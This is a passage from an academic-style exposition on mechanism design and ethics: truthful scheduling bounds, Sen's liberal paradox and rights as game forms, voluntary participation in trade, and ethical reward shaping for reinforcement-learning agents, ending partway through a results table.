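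The mechanism may also use the wrong sum. It adds up what agents would pay, which equals the sum of their well-being only if money matters equally to all of them. Suppose B feels everything twice as strongly in state 2 as in state 1, including the value of money. The sum of well-being then favours y in state 2, as before. But B would still pay only 2 for y, because giving up money also matters twice as much to it, so the mechanism selects x. Similarly, a poor agent may offer less than a rich one for something it needs more. Weights could correct this, but to set them the designer would again need outside evidence, this time about how much money matters to each agent, so payments don't solve the problem of interpersonal comparison.

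### The heaviest load

The egalitarian designer in the task example wants to minimise the heaviest load, which computer scientists call the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes. This is maximin if a machine's welfare depends only on its hours of work and falls as they increase. Hours are assumed to be comparable across machines, and a machine's willingness to trade them for money can reveal them. So the obstacle that ruled out maximin in the division problem does not arise here.

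Roberts' theorem does not settle the matter either, because it requires unrestricted valuations, while a machine's valuation depends only on its own tasks. When valuations are restricted, a truthful rule can be something other than an affine maximiser. Mishra and Sen give an example with two agents, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, hoped that their proof would help extend the theorem to restricted settings such as scheduling.

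The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does badly at minimizing the heaviest load, which is 4 hours in the example, compared with 1.1 at best. If the example has n machines and n tasks, the mechanism's heaviest load is n hours and the lowest possible is slightly more than one hour, so the ratio approaches n as machine 1's advantage shrinks. The ratio can never exceed n, because the mechanism minimizes total hours. Its heaviest load is at most that total, and under any other assignment the busiest machine must do at least one nth of that total.

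Giving every machine one task regardless of the reports would work in this example, and no machine would have a reason to lie. But it would fail badly if machine 2 needed a hundred hours for its task and machine 1 needed one hour. A good mechanism has to respond to the reported times, but only in ways that don't reward lying.

An example with two machines and four tasks shows this. Suppose every task takes either machine one hour, and the mechanism gives each machine two tasks, as it must to minimise the heaviest load. The payment machine 1 receives for any set of tasks can depend only on machine 2's report, so machine 1 effectively faces a price list, and the two tasks it gets are its best deal on that list. Now suppose machine 1 can do those two tasks in almost no time but would need slightly more than an hour for each of the others. The price list is unchanged because machine 2's report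 is the same. Machine 1's two tasks are now strictly its best deal, so a truthful mechanism must still give it exactly those two. Machine 2 therefore works for two hours, although giving one of its tasks to machine 1, which is almost idle, would cut the heaviest load to about one hour. Nisan and Ronen extend the argument to other initial divisions of the tasks and conclude that no deterministic (non-randomised) truthful mechanism can guarantee a heaviest load below twice the optimum.

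### The Nisan–Ronen conjecture

Nisan and Ronen also conjectured that the true limit is n, so that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better guarantee than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. They proved this for two classes of mechanisms. In one, the payment for a set of tasks is the sum of separate payments for each task. In the other, the payment depends only on the reported times for the tasks in that set.

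The general case took more than twenty years to settle. Researchers raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.41, 2.62, 2.755 and 3, and then to roughly the square root of n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) closed the gap by proving that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee better than n times the optimum, even if the designer has unlimited computing power. Without the truthfulness requirement, a fast algorithm can always get within twice the optimum, so most of the loss comes from incentives.

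The proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. With all other reports fixed, a truthful mechanism gives such a task to one of the two machines if that machine's time is below a threshold, and the machine loses the task if its time is above. The proof gives every pair of machines a very large number of these tasks. It then finds one machine, the root, and for each of the other n − 1 machines picks one task that the root shares with that machine. Each of the other machines would need about z hours for its task, and the root's thresholds add up to at least about (n − 1)z hours. The hardest step is to choose the tasks so that the root gets all of them at once when its time for each is just below the threshold.

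The root's load is then about (n − 1)z hours, although the other machines could have finished the same tasks in about z hours by doing one each. The last step of the proof is to add a z-hour task that only the root can do, which raises the root's load to about nz hours. In the best assignment, the root does only that task and the others do one each, so everyone finishes after about z hours, and the ratio between the two times is n.

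### Tossing coins

Randomness helps, but only by about half. A randomised mechanism is *universally truthful* if honesty is a dominant strategy even for a machine that knows the random outcomes in advance. It is *truthful in expectation*, which is easier to achieve, if honesty maximises a machine's expected utility before those outcomes are known.

Nisan and Ronen gave a universally truthful mechanism for two machines that keeps the expected heaviest load to at most 7/4 times the optimum, which beats the deterministic limit of 2. In *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (2015), Mu'alem and Schapira proved that no universally truthful mechanism for n machines can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/n. Because this bound is always below 2, it remained an open question for years whether some randomised mechanism could come close to the optimum for any number of machines.

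Three papers ended that hope within months. In September, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proved that the ratio must grow in proportion to n for universally truthful mechanisms that choose from a discrete list of deterministic ones. The bound was about 0.086(n − 1). In November, the same team's *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) raised it to (n + 1)/2 and extended it to every mechanism that is truthful in expectation. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proved the same bound by another route. Both teams used OpenAI models to help with their November proofs.

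| Type of truthful mechanism | No mechanism can guarantee less than | Best known guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | n | n |
| Universally truthful | (n + 1)/2 | n/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than n |
| Truthful in expectation | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 5)/2 |
| Deterministic, with tasks that machines can split | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

*Each entry is a multiple of the lowest possible heaviest load.*

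The universally truthful mechanism in the table assigns each task by lottery among the machines that need at most twice as long as the fastest. A machine's chance is inversely proportional to the square of its time. In the four-machine example, machine 1 has about a 29 per cent chance of getting each task, and each of the others has about a 24 per cent chance. The expected heaviest load is about 2.3 hours, compared with 4 hours under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism and 1.1 hours under the best possible assignment.

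The first step in deriving (n + 1)/2 is to replace each machine's chance of getting a task with a share of that task, so a machine with a 30 per cent chance does 30 per cent of the task. The resulting mechanism is still truthful, and its heaviest load is no greater than the expected heaviest load of the original, so it is enough to prove the bound for mechanisms that split tasks.

Now suppose the mechanism handles each task separately. If two machines can each do a task in one hour and no other machine can do it in a reasonable time, their shares of it add up to one. Four machines form six pairs, so with one such task per pair, the shares add up to six, and some machine's shares must add up to at least 1.5. We call this machine the root, keep only its three shared tasks, and add a one-hour task that only the root can do. Its load is then at least 2.5 hours, while the best assignment takes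 one hour. With n machines, the same count gives a load of at least (n − 1)/2 + 1 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

Researchers already knew this argument, but a mechanism need not handle tasks separately. The root might do half of each shared task when that task appears alone and much less when all of them appear together. Anastasiadis and colleagues address this by placing many parallel tasks between each pair of machines and adding many others that some machine can do in zero time. They average the mechanism over the number and order of these tasks, which preserves the machines' incentive to report honestly and the mechanism's guarantee. In the limit, replacing one zero-time task with another does not change which machines do the remaining tasks. The incentives of the two machines competing for any pair of parallel tasks then force each machine's utility to be a simple sum over those tasks. As the number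 of parallel tasks grows, the root gets almost all of the share it would get if the mechanism handled each task separately.

Wang, Xu and Zhang instead measure how much the assignment of one task depends on which other tasks are present. They show that any truthful mechanism with a finite guarantee can be replaced by one with almost the same guarantee, in which only groups of fewer than n tasks affect one another. They then build a random set of tasks around a root and include each task with the same small probability. As this probability rises, the best assignment quickly benefits from running the machines in parallel. The root's expected load is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 in the probability, so it cannot change as sharply.

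### Where the bounds do not apply

All these bounds apply to mechanisms that must make honesty a dominant strategy and work for every possible combination of times. If the machines know one another's times, a staged mechanism with fines, like those proposed for Solomon's dilemma, can in principle minimise the heaviest load exactly.

A designer who knows how the times are distributed can also do better. In their review of earlier work, Anastasiadis and colleagues report that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism stays within a factor of order log n/log log n of the optimum when the times are random and satisfy certain independence and symmetry conditions. If each processing time can take only one of two known values, a deterministic truthful mechanism achieves a factor of 2. Among mechanisms that use predictions of the times, one stays within a constant factor of the optimum when the predictions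 are accurate and within a factor of order n when they are not.

The designer can also wait until the work is done before paying. Nisan and Ronen show that an optimal mechanism exists if the designer can observe how long each task took. The mechanism reimburses each machine for its hours and adds a bonus that falls as the heaviest load rises, so each machine gains most when the heaviest load is as small as possible. However, finding the best assignment may take an impractical amount of computation.

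Machines that differ only in speed are an easier case. If the designer knows the size of each task, the only private information about each machine is its speed. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed in 2001 that payments can make honesty a dominant strategy whenever a machine never gets more work by reporting a lower speed. At least one rule for choosing an optimal assignment has this property, so a truthful mechanism can minimise the heaviest load exactly. The four machines in the example differ only in speed, since each needs the same time for every task. A designer who knew this in advance could have given them one task each. The impossibility results depend on allowing machines to be fast at some tasks and slow at others, as agents with different skills usually are.

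Equalizing load also differs from equalizing welfare. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, machine 1 does all the work and gains 0.4, while the idle machines gain nothing, so the most heavily loaded machine has the highest utility in the model. If money fully compensates for long hours, an egalitarian should therefore look at payments minus effort. They should care about the heaviest load only if money does not fully compensate, or if others have to wait until the last machine finishes.

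On that measure, the payments have a different drawback. If the designer wants the lowest total and honesty as a dominant strategy, each machine keeps the full benefit of any advantage that only it knows about, so none of that benefit can go to the machines that are worse off. For example, if machine 1 needed half an hour per task instead of an hour, its gain would rise from 0.4 to 2.4, an increase equal to the two hours it saves. The designer may charge machine 1 a fee based on the other machines' reports, but the fee cannot rise with machine 1's own speed, or machine 1 would have a reason to hide that speed.

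## Rights: Sen's two readers and one book

Total hours and the heaviest load both depend on how the agents fare, but a right can protect a person's choice even when overriding it would please more people. A liberal would let you paint your walls pink even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) states this idea in "an extremely weak form" and proves that it still conflicts with the Pareto principle. That principle says that society should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one.

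Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. One of them can read it, or nobody can.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Two rights and the Pareto principle now rule out all three outcomes:

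- **Prude's right.** "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Prude reads, which is Prude's business. Prude prefers the second, so society should not choose "Prude reads".
- **Lewd's right.** "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd reads. Lewd prefers the first, so society should not choose "nobody reads".
- **The Pareto principle.** Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so society should not choose "Lewd reads".

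These judgments form a cycle. "Nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads", which is better than "Lewd reads", which is better than "nobody reads".

The problem extends beyond this book. An agent is *decisive* over two outcomes if society never chooses the one the agent likes less when the other is available. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two agents each be decisive over at least one pair. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both minimal liberalism and the Pareto principle for all possible preferences. Suppose agent 1 is decisive over w₁ and w₂, and agent 2 over z₁ and z₂. From best to worst, agent 1 ranks the outcomes z₂, w₁, w₂, z₁, and agent 2 ranks them w₂, z₁, z₂, w₁. Everyone else also prefers z₂ to w₁ and w₂ to z₁. The two rights rule out w₂ and z₂, and the Pareto principle rules out w₁ and z₁, so none of the four outcomes can be chosen.

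Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Of the two people choosing shirts, one wants to match and the other wants to differ. If each is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that person's own shirt, the second person's right rules out every outcome where the shirts match and the first person's right rules out the rest, because the protected preferences form a cycle. An assignment of rights is *coherent* if the protected preferences can never form such a cycle by themselves, so the shirt rights are not coherent.

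Sen's own solution to the paradox was to restrict the Pareto principle. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Suzumura (2007) explains that this solution relies on a "liberal" person, who asks society to ignore any of their preferences that conflict with other people's preferences about their own affairs. If the rights are coherent, one such person is enough to avoid the paradox. Suppose Lewd is liberal. The two rights together rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", so Lewd asks society to ignore his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads". The Pareto principle then no longer rules out "Lewd reads", and society can choose it. But a designer cannot tell from Lewd's play whether he is liberal, because wanting society to ignore a preference does not change which outcomes he would pursue.

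### Letting each reader decide

A liberal might simply let each person decide what to read. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that this is impossible with a single copy, since someone has to allocate it. So give each person a copy, which adds a fourth outcome in which both read. Suppose this is the worst outcome for Prude and the best for Lewd. The table scores each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Prude's score first:

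| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Prude does not read** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Prude's dominant strategy is not to read and Lewd's is to read, so the only equilibrium is that Lewd reads alone. Each has decided about his own reading without interference, yet both would prefer that Prude alone had read. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

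Gibbard considered a weaker right, which protects a person's preference about their own affairs only if they hold it regardless of what the other person does. This removes the conflict over shirts, because neither person prefers a colour unconditionally. The conflict over the book remains, because Prude prefers not to read it regardless of what Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read it regardless of what Prude does. The weaker rights therefore still leave only "Lewd reads alone", which the Pareto principle rules out.

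### A limit on outcomes or a power to act

Sen and Gibbard treat a right as a limit on which outcomes society may choose, given what people prefer. Robert Nozick, Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura treat a right as a power to act, defined by the rules of the game and not by people's preferences. For Gärdenfors, a right is the ability of a person or group to restrict the outcomes to a certain set. Someone with the right to choose their own shirt can restrict the outcomes to those in which it is white, or to those in which it is blue, but cannot decide what anyone else wears.

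Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura support this view with a case in which two people choose shirts at the same moment without knowing each other's preferences:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | both white | both blue | 1 white, 2 blue | 1 blue, 2 white |
| Person 2 | 1 white, 2 blue | 1 blue, 2 white | both white | both blue |

Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad, which for each of them is white. Person 2 would rather have worn blue while person 1 wore white, so the outcome violates person 2's right if that right makes person 2 decisive over those two outcomes. But person 2 chose white freely, and it is hard to see what right anyone has violated.

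If both are instead optimistic and choose the shirt with the best possible result, person 1 still wears white but person 2 wears blue. As Pattanaik and Xu observe, the outcome has changed although nobody's preferences have, and this is what should happen when people choose for themselves. A rule that selects outcomes from preferences alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The two views also disagree about Sen's original case. Suppose somebody offers the single copy to Prude first, and to Lewd if Prude declines. Prude knows that Lewd would read it, so he takes the book and reads it himself. This outcome is efficient and Prude chose it, but it violates his right in Sen's sense because he would have preferred that nobody read the book. If Lewd gets the first offer, he takes it, because if he declined, Prude would too, and nobody would read it. The reader therefore depends on who gets the first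 offer, even though both procedures let people accept or refuse the book.

Sen's best reply concerns how society decides which powers to grant. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) gives the example of a smoker and a non-smoker sharing a train compartment. Under one set of rules, the smoker may smoke and the non-smoker may leave. Under the other, the smoker needs the non-smoker's permission. Both give each passenger something to decide, so the railway cannot choose between them on the basis of freedom to act. It has to consider how the rules affect the passengers, such as whether someone must breathe smoke or give up a seat. Sen therefore warned in 1992, "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", where a *game form* is a mechanism considered apart from the players' preferences.

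Pattanaik and Xu raise another difficulty for the power view, which is that a list of permitted acts leaves out motives. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, so the same act can respect or violate the worker's right depending on the motive. Still, for decisions such as what to wear or read, the power view fits ordinary thinking better. Sen's reply shows that outcomes matter when society assigns powers, but not that a free choice violates the chooser's right whenever the chooser would have preferred a different result.

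### Why implementation theory overlooks powers

The power view is awkward for a designer who uses Maskin and Sjostrom's consequentialist definition of implementation. Suppose a censor knows the two readers' preferences and orders Lewd to read the book and Prude not to. The outcome is the same as when each decides for himself, so under that definition, the two procedures are equally good in that state. On the power view, only the procedure that lets each reader decide respects anyone's rights.

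The general mechanism described earlier can meet one of these concerns without the other. The outcomes a lone dissenter can obtain depend on the preferences the other agents announce for it, so it does not control its own affairs. The mechanism still succeeds if all its equilibrium outcomes are acceptable.

Even the order of moves can change people's powers. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, compares two ways of letting two people choose their shirts. If they choose at the same time, neither can guarantee a match. If person 2 first sees what person 1 is wearing, person 2 can guarantee either a match or a difference, which is more power than the right to choose one's own shirt gives. Peleg therefore requires a mechanism to give each group exactly the powers that its rights confer.

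This requirement can leave the designer without an equilibrium. Peleg proves that if one person wants their shirts to match and the other wants them to differ, no mechanism that gives them exactly the shirt powers has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Neither can guarantee a match or a difference, so whatever one does, the other can respond to get the result they prefer. Peleg suggests letting them randomise or, if that is not possible, changing their rights.

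A list of what each group can guarantee may be too coarse to describe rights fully. In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) distinguishes between the protocol people follow, their autonomy and their power, and gives a condition under which the list captures everything that matters about rights. Deb notes that this condition can be read as a rejection of consequentialism.

In a newer approach, *Implementation via rights structures* (Koray and Yildiz, 2018), the designer chooses a distribution of power, called a rights structure, instead of a game form. With at least three agents, a class of rights structures can implement exactly the same rules as Nash equilibrium. *Mechanism Design with Farsighted Agents* finds that Maskin monotonicity also determines which single-outcome rules a rights structure can implement when agents look several moves ahead. So giving agents powers instead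 of messages does not remove the main limit on what a designer can achieve. Both papers also treat powers as tools for reaching chosen outcomes, whereas a defender of rights would want some powers fixed before the designer starts.

### Which rights can a designer implement?

If rights are limits on outcomes, they can be part of a social choice rule, and the usual tests of implementability apply to that rule. Peleg proves that no rule satisfying both minimal liberalism and *unanimity* is implementable in Nash equilibrium. Unanimity requires only that if everyone ranks the same outcome first, the rule accept that outcome and no other.

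Unanimity is much weaker than the Pareto principle, and some rules satisfy both unanimity and minimal liberalism. But no monotonic rule does, because a monotonic rule that respects unanimity must also respect the Pareto principle, which is incompatible with minimal liberalism by Sen's theorem. Suppose a monotonic rule accepts b although everyone prefers a to b. If a then rises to the top of everyone's ranking, b has not fallen below any new option, so the rule must still accept b. But unanimity now allows only a, so the rule violates unanimity.

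In Sen's example, a designer who puts rights before efficiency accepts only "Lewd reads". Suppose Prude's ranking changes to "Prude reads", "nobody reads", "Lewd reads". Both people now rank "Prude reads" first, so unanimity requires it. But Prude still ranks "Lewd reads" last, and Lewd's ranking has not changed, so any equilibrium that led to "Lewd reads" before is still an equilibrium, even though the designer no longer accepts that outcome.

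Rights also tend to violate the no-veto-power condition, which requires a rule to accept any outcome that everyone but one person ranks first. If everyone but you most prefers an outcome where your walls are white, your right to pink walls requires the rule to reject it. Maskin's general theorem then does not apply, although the rule may still be implementable.

One right that can be implemented is the right to keep the status quo. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a rule that accepts every outcome that all agents like at least as much as some fixed outcome, a₀. Each agent can block any outcome it likes less than a₀, so the rule violates the no-veto-power condition. But the rule is monotonic, because if an accepted outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking, everyone still likes it at least as much as a₀. They show that the rule is implementable with three or more agents. The unwanted outcomes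 that can defeat the general mechanism do not arise here, because a dissenter can always ask for a₀ and will accept only an outcome it likes at least as much.

The rule does not contradict Peleg's theorem, because it also accepts a₀ when everyone ranks something else first. The designer can even add weak Pareto efficiency and keep monotonicity. The blocking rights still cause no cycle, because they all protect the same outcome. However, they are not the rights a liberal wants, because they give each person control over other people's affairs as well as their own. If the status quo is that nobody reads the book, Prude can block any change, including Lewd reading his own book.

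### Inefficient equilibria and contracts

Rights defined as powers can still conflict with efficiency. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes*, found several versions of Sen's paradox for such rights. Peleg derives one version from their work, which says that if two people can each prevent the same outcome, then for some preferences the game has an inefficient equilibrium.

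To see why, suppose each of the two chooses a strategy that prevents outcome a, and the result is x. Neither can bring about a alone, because the other is still preventing it, and nor can anyone else. If everyone ranks a first and x second, nobody gains by changing strategy, even though everyone would prefer a. In the game with two copies, a could be "Prude alone reads", which Prude can prevent by not reading and Lewd can prevent by reading. With the original preferences the problem is worse, because both people have dominant strategies that prevent a.

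Prude and Lewd would both gain from a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. But each would want to break the contract, so someone would have to enforce it. Gibbard accepted such bargains, holding that a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". Grüner likewise points out in *Freedom* (2023) that Sen's framework does not allow free individuals to make efficient contracts.

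Whether people should be able to sign away a right is a further moral question. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, consider a mine owner who wants her workers to attend church. A worker is unemployed and does not attend. The two rank the possibilities as follows:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | job, no church | job, church | no job, no church | no job, church |
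| Owner | job, church | no job, church | no job, no church | job, no church |

If the worker can give up his freedom of worship in the employment contract, he takes the job and attends church. If he cannot give it up, he would stop attending once employed. The owner expects this and does not hire him, so both get their third choice instead of something better. This assumes that she cannot dismiss him without his consent, since otherwise she could keep him in church by threatening to dismiss him.

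An inalienable right can therefore leave even the person it protects worse off. A defender of the right would reply that the owner should not have this sort of control over a worker who needs a job. McQuillin and Sugden add that each group can guarantee the same things at the start under both legal regimes. The regimes differ in what the worker can still decide after he has signed, so a designer has to specify powers at later stages too.

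### Choosing the rights first

Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society choose a rights system before people play the game it defines. In the first stage, people judge each system together with the outcome it would produce, and a democratic procedure combines their judgments to choose one. In the second stage, people's preferences become known and they play the game.

In the train compartment, the smoker prefers smoking alone to smoking in company, and either to not smoking. The non-smoker most wants to sit in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the smoker may smoke freely, then in equilibrium the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and both stay in clean air. Each result is one passenger's favourite, so both are efficient, and the Pareto principle does not determine who should have the right.

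A passenger may also care about the rules themselves, and think it fair that smoking requires permission, whatever the outcome. Suzumura and Yoshihara let people express such views in the first stage and give conditions under which a democratic procedure can choose a system that is liberal and efficient and has an equilibrium for all preferences. Requiring an equilibrium for all preferences restricts what can count as a liberal system, because Peleg's result about the shirts means that a system with full rights of that kind would sometimes have none.

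Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, distinguish clearly private matters, such as how a person sleeps, from those in which people affect one another, such as smoking in public. They discuss an objection to Sen by Michael Farrell, who argued that if two outcomes differ only in a private matter, there is no social choice to make between them. He thought society should choose between groups of outcomes and leave the choice within each group to individuals. But he conceded that people would fight over which matters count as private. Prude, for example, presumably thinks that what Lewd reads affects other people.

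Under the two-stage approach, the procedure is part of the outcome, so the designer has to choose both together. For example, "Lewd reads because he decided to" is possible only under a mechanism that lets Lewd decide.

### Kaplow and Shavell's argument

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that Sen's conflict extends to every non-welfarist standard. Suppose a standard ranks one outcome above another although everyone is equally well off in both. For example, it might favour "Lewd chooses to read" over "Lewd reads on the censor's orders". Now give everyone a small sum of money in the second outcome, so that everyone prefers it. If the standard changes smoothly with money, it will still favour the first outcome when the sum is small enough, which violates the Pareto principle.

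The argument is valid, but its assumptions leave room for three replies. The first is that a standard need not change smoothly. It could consider rights only when the Pareto principle does not rank the options, so even a penny for everyone would reverse the ranking. This avoids the conflict, but a right would then never outweigh a gain to everyone, however small.

Another reply is that Kaplow and Shavell's argument compares outcomes while holding people's preferences fixed. A standard can respect the Pareto principle for every set of preferences and still use information other than welfare, as the rule that accepts all efficient and envy-free divisions does. Like Arrow's theorem, the argument also concerns a complete ranking, which a designer does not need.

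The remaining reply is to give up the Pareto principle in some cases. According to Suzumura, Sen concluded that society should not apply the principle without regard to people's motives. Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book, but only because each wants to control what the other reads. Their agreement is a weaker reason for action than an agreement between two people about their own lives. Kaplow and Shavell show that giving a right independent weight can make everyone worse off, but whether the right is worth that loss remains a moral question.

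### The right not to take part

Agents who have a right to keep the status quo can refuse to take part in a mechanism. The earlier positive result for this right assumed that the agents know one another's preferences. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that voluntary participation can make efficient trade impossible when agents lack this knowledge.

Suppose a seller values an item at c and a buyer values it at v. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own value. Trade is efficient whenever v is greater than c. The average gain from efficient trade is 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero.

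As in the earlier example of a sale, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would give each party the whole gain whenever they trade. Together the two would receive 1/3 on average, leaving the designer 1/6 short. No other scheme can avoid a shortfall, even if honesty only has to be best on average instead of dominant. Keeping reports honest determines how much more the buyer must gain when its value is higher. A buyer with a value of 0 will stay away if it expects a loss, so the buyer must gain at least 1/6 on average. The seller must also gain at least 1/6 on average, but trade creates an average of only 1/6 for the two to share.

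The designer could cover the shortfall on average by charging each party 1/12 in advance. But a buyer with value v expects to gain only v²/2 before the fee, which is less than 1/12 when v is below about 0.41. Such a buyer would refuse to take part, as would a seller with a value above about 0.59. Under the best voluntary mechanism, the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Their average gain is then 9/64, about 84 per cent of the gain from efficient trade.

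Grüner cites a 1979 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, which shows that a benevolent designer who can use payments and compel participation can always achieve efficiency. In this example, then, the right to refuse forfeits about 16 per cent of the possible gain, and Grüner asks why a society would ever grant that right.

His answer is that the designer may not be benevolent. A ruler who can compel participation can also use the mechanism to take from the participants, and politicians competing for votes may favour some people at others' expense. Whether the benefits of a right to refuse outweigh its drawbacks depends on the problem. In Grüner's model of vaccination, where everyone's choice affects others in the same way, requiring the rules to treat equal people equally can be enough. In his model of free speech, where people's interests are opposed, equal treatment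 may not be enough, and only the right to reject the mechanism prevents inefficient and very unequal results.

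## Beneficence through rewards: the ethical gathering game

A designer who trains the agents can shape their objectives as well as the rules they play under. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2022), in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, propose a way to shape the objectives of agents that use *reinforcement learning*, meaning they learn from numerical rewards by trial and error. The designer adds rewards for good conduct to the agents' existing rewards and makes the added rewards just large enough for good conduct to be each agent's best strategy.

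The same researchers later tested the method in the ethical gathering game. Two agents move around a grid of twelve squares, three of which grow apples. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, but agent 2 is the better gatherer and gets the apple whenever both reach it together. Either agent may put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. The researchers keep two kinds of reward separate:

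| What the agent does | Individual reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spends a step with fewer than ten apples | −1 | 0 |
| Gathers an apple | +1 | 0 |
| Donates when it has more than ten apples and the box has room | −1 | +0.7 |
| Takes from the box when it already has ten or more | 0 | −1 |

The ethical rewards are meant to express the value of beneficence. One part penalises wrongdoing and the other rewards praiseworthy acts. Both apply equally to the two agents, and neither depends on whether the other agent survives.

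### Finding the ethical weight

During training, each agent receives a single combined reward:

individual reward + w × ethical reward,

where w is the *ethical weight*. To find w, the designer works with *policies*, which are rules that give an agent's action in every situation:

1. **Find the target behaviour.** For each agent, hold the others' behaviour fixed and compute the policy that earns the most ethical reward. If several policies tie, choose the one with the most individual reward.
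2. **Find a weight for each agent.** Assume that the others follow their target policies, and find the smallest w at which the agent's own target policy earns at least as much combined reward as any alternative.
3. **Use the largest of these weights for everyone**, plus a small margin.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work through an example in which two agents walk to their destinations and litter may block either one's path. An agent gets an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the litter into a bin and a penalty of 10 for pushing it onto the other agent. The closest competitor to binning the litter is pushing it harmlessly aside, which is quicker. The table gives the total rewards from each policy, with later rewards counting for less:

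| | Binning: individual, ethical | Pushing aside: individual, ethical | Weight that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left agent | −0.59, 2.4 | 0.59, 0 | 1.18 ÷ 2.4 = 0.49 |
| Right agent | 0.59, 2.4 | 2.27, 0 | 1.68 ÷ 2.4 = 0.70 |

The right agent gives up more reward by binning the litter, so it needs the higher weight. The researchers set w to 0.71 for both agents, which gives the right agent 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.29 from binning, slightly more than the 2.27 it gets from pushing the litter aside. Both agents learned to use the bin.

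### What the guarantee requires

The method rests on a theorem that applies when each agent has a policy that, whatever the others do, earns the most ethical reward and serves the agent's own goals at least as well as any other ethical policy. Some finite weight on the ethical reward then makes this policy a dominant strategy.

The proof relies on the game having finitely many states and actions, and therefore finitely many deterministic policies. A less ethical policy may bring an agent more individual reward, but it always loses some ethical reward. Because there are finitely many policies, a large enough weight on ethical reward makes the loss outweigh the gain for every less ethical policy. If an agent could make its violations arbitrarily small, there might be no such weight.

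Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that any slightly larger weight eliminates all unethical Nash equilibria. If the agents' policies are unethical, some agent would do at least as well at the original weight by switching to its ethical policy. At the larger weight it would do strictly better, so the unethical policies cannot be an equilibrium. All remaining equilibria are therefore ethical, which is the kind of uniqueness that matters most for a moral objective. The team's later papers require only that at least one equilibrium be ethical, which is a weaker guarantee.

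Step 2 considers only the case in which the other agents behave well, but the same weight must also be enough when they behave badly, so calculating it takes a further assumption. The method is meant for situations where a few agents can do everything that morality requires, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child. There, an agent is hardest to motivate when the others are already helping, so a weight that works in that case works in all the others.

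The gathering game does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, which require a policy that avoids every penalty and also earns as much as possible from donations. No such policy exists in the game, because an agent with ten apples could take one from the box, for an ethical penalty of 1, and put it back for an ethical reward of 0.7. It would lose more than it gained, but it would collect more rewards for donating than an agent that never took apples it did not need.

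This does no harm when the reward for donating is 0.7. With a reward of 5, however, each round trip would bring a net ethical reward of 4, contrary to the researchers' argument that any other positive reward would work equally well. Raising the ethical weight would only increase the gain from each trip. The method takes the ethical rewards as given and provides no way to check whether they express the intended value, so the researchers recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design.

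### Survival and inequality

In the experiment, each agent learned independently using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The agents trained for 60,000 episodes in each environment. The researchers then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps with each of three box sizes, and another 50 with agents trained without ethical rewards. The Gini ratio in the table measures inequality, from 0 when both agents have the same number of apples to 1 when one agent has them all.

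| | Ethical weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples left in the box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
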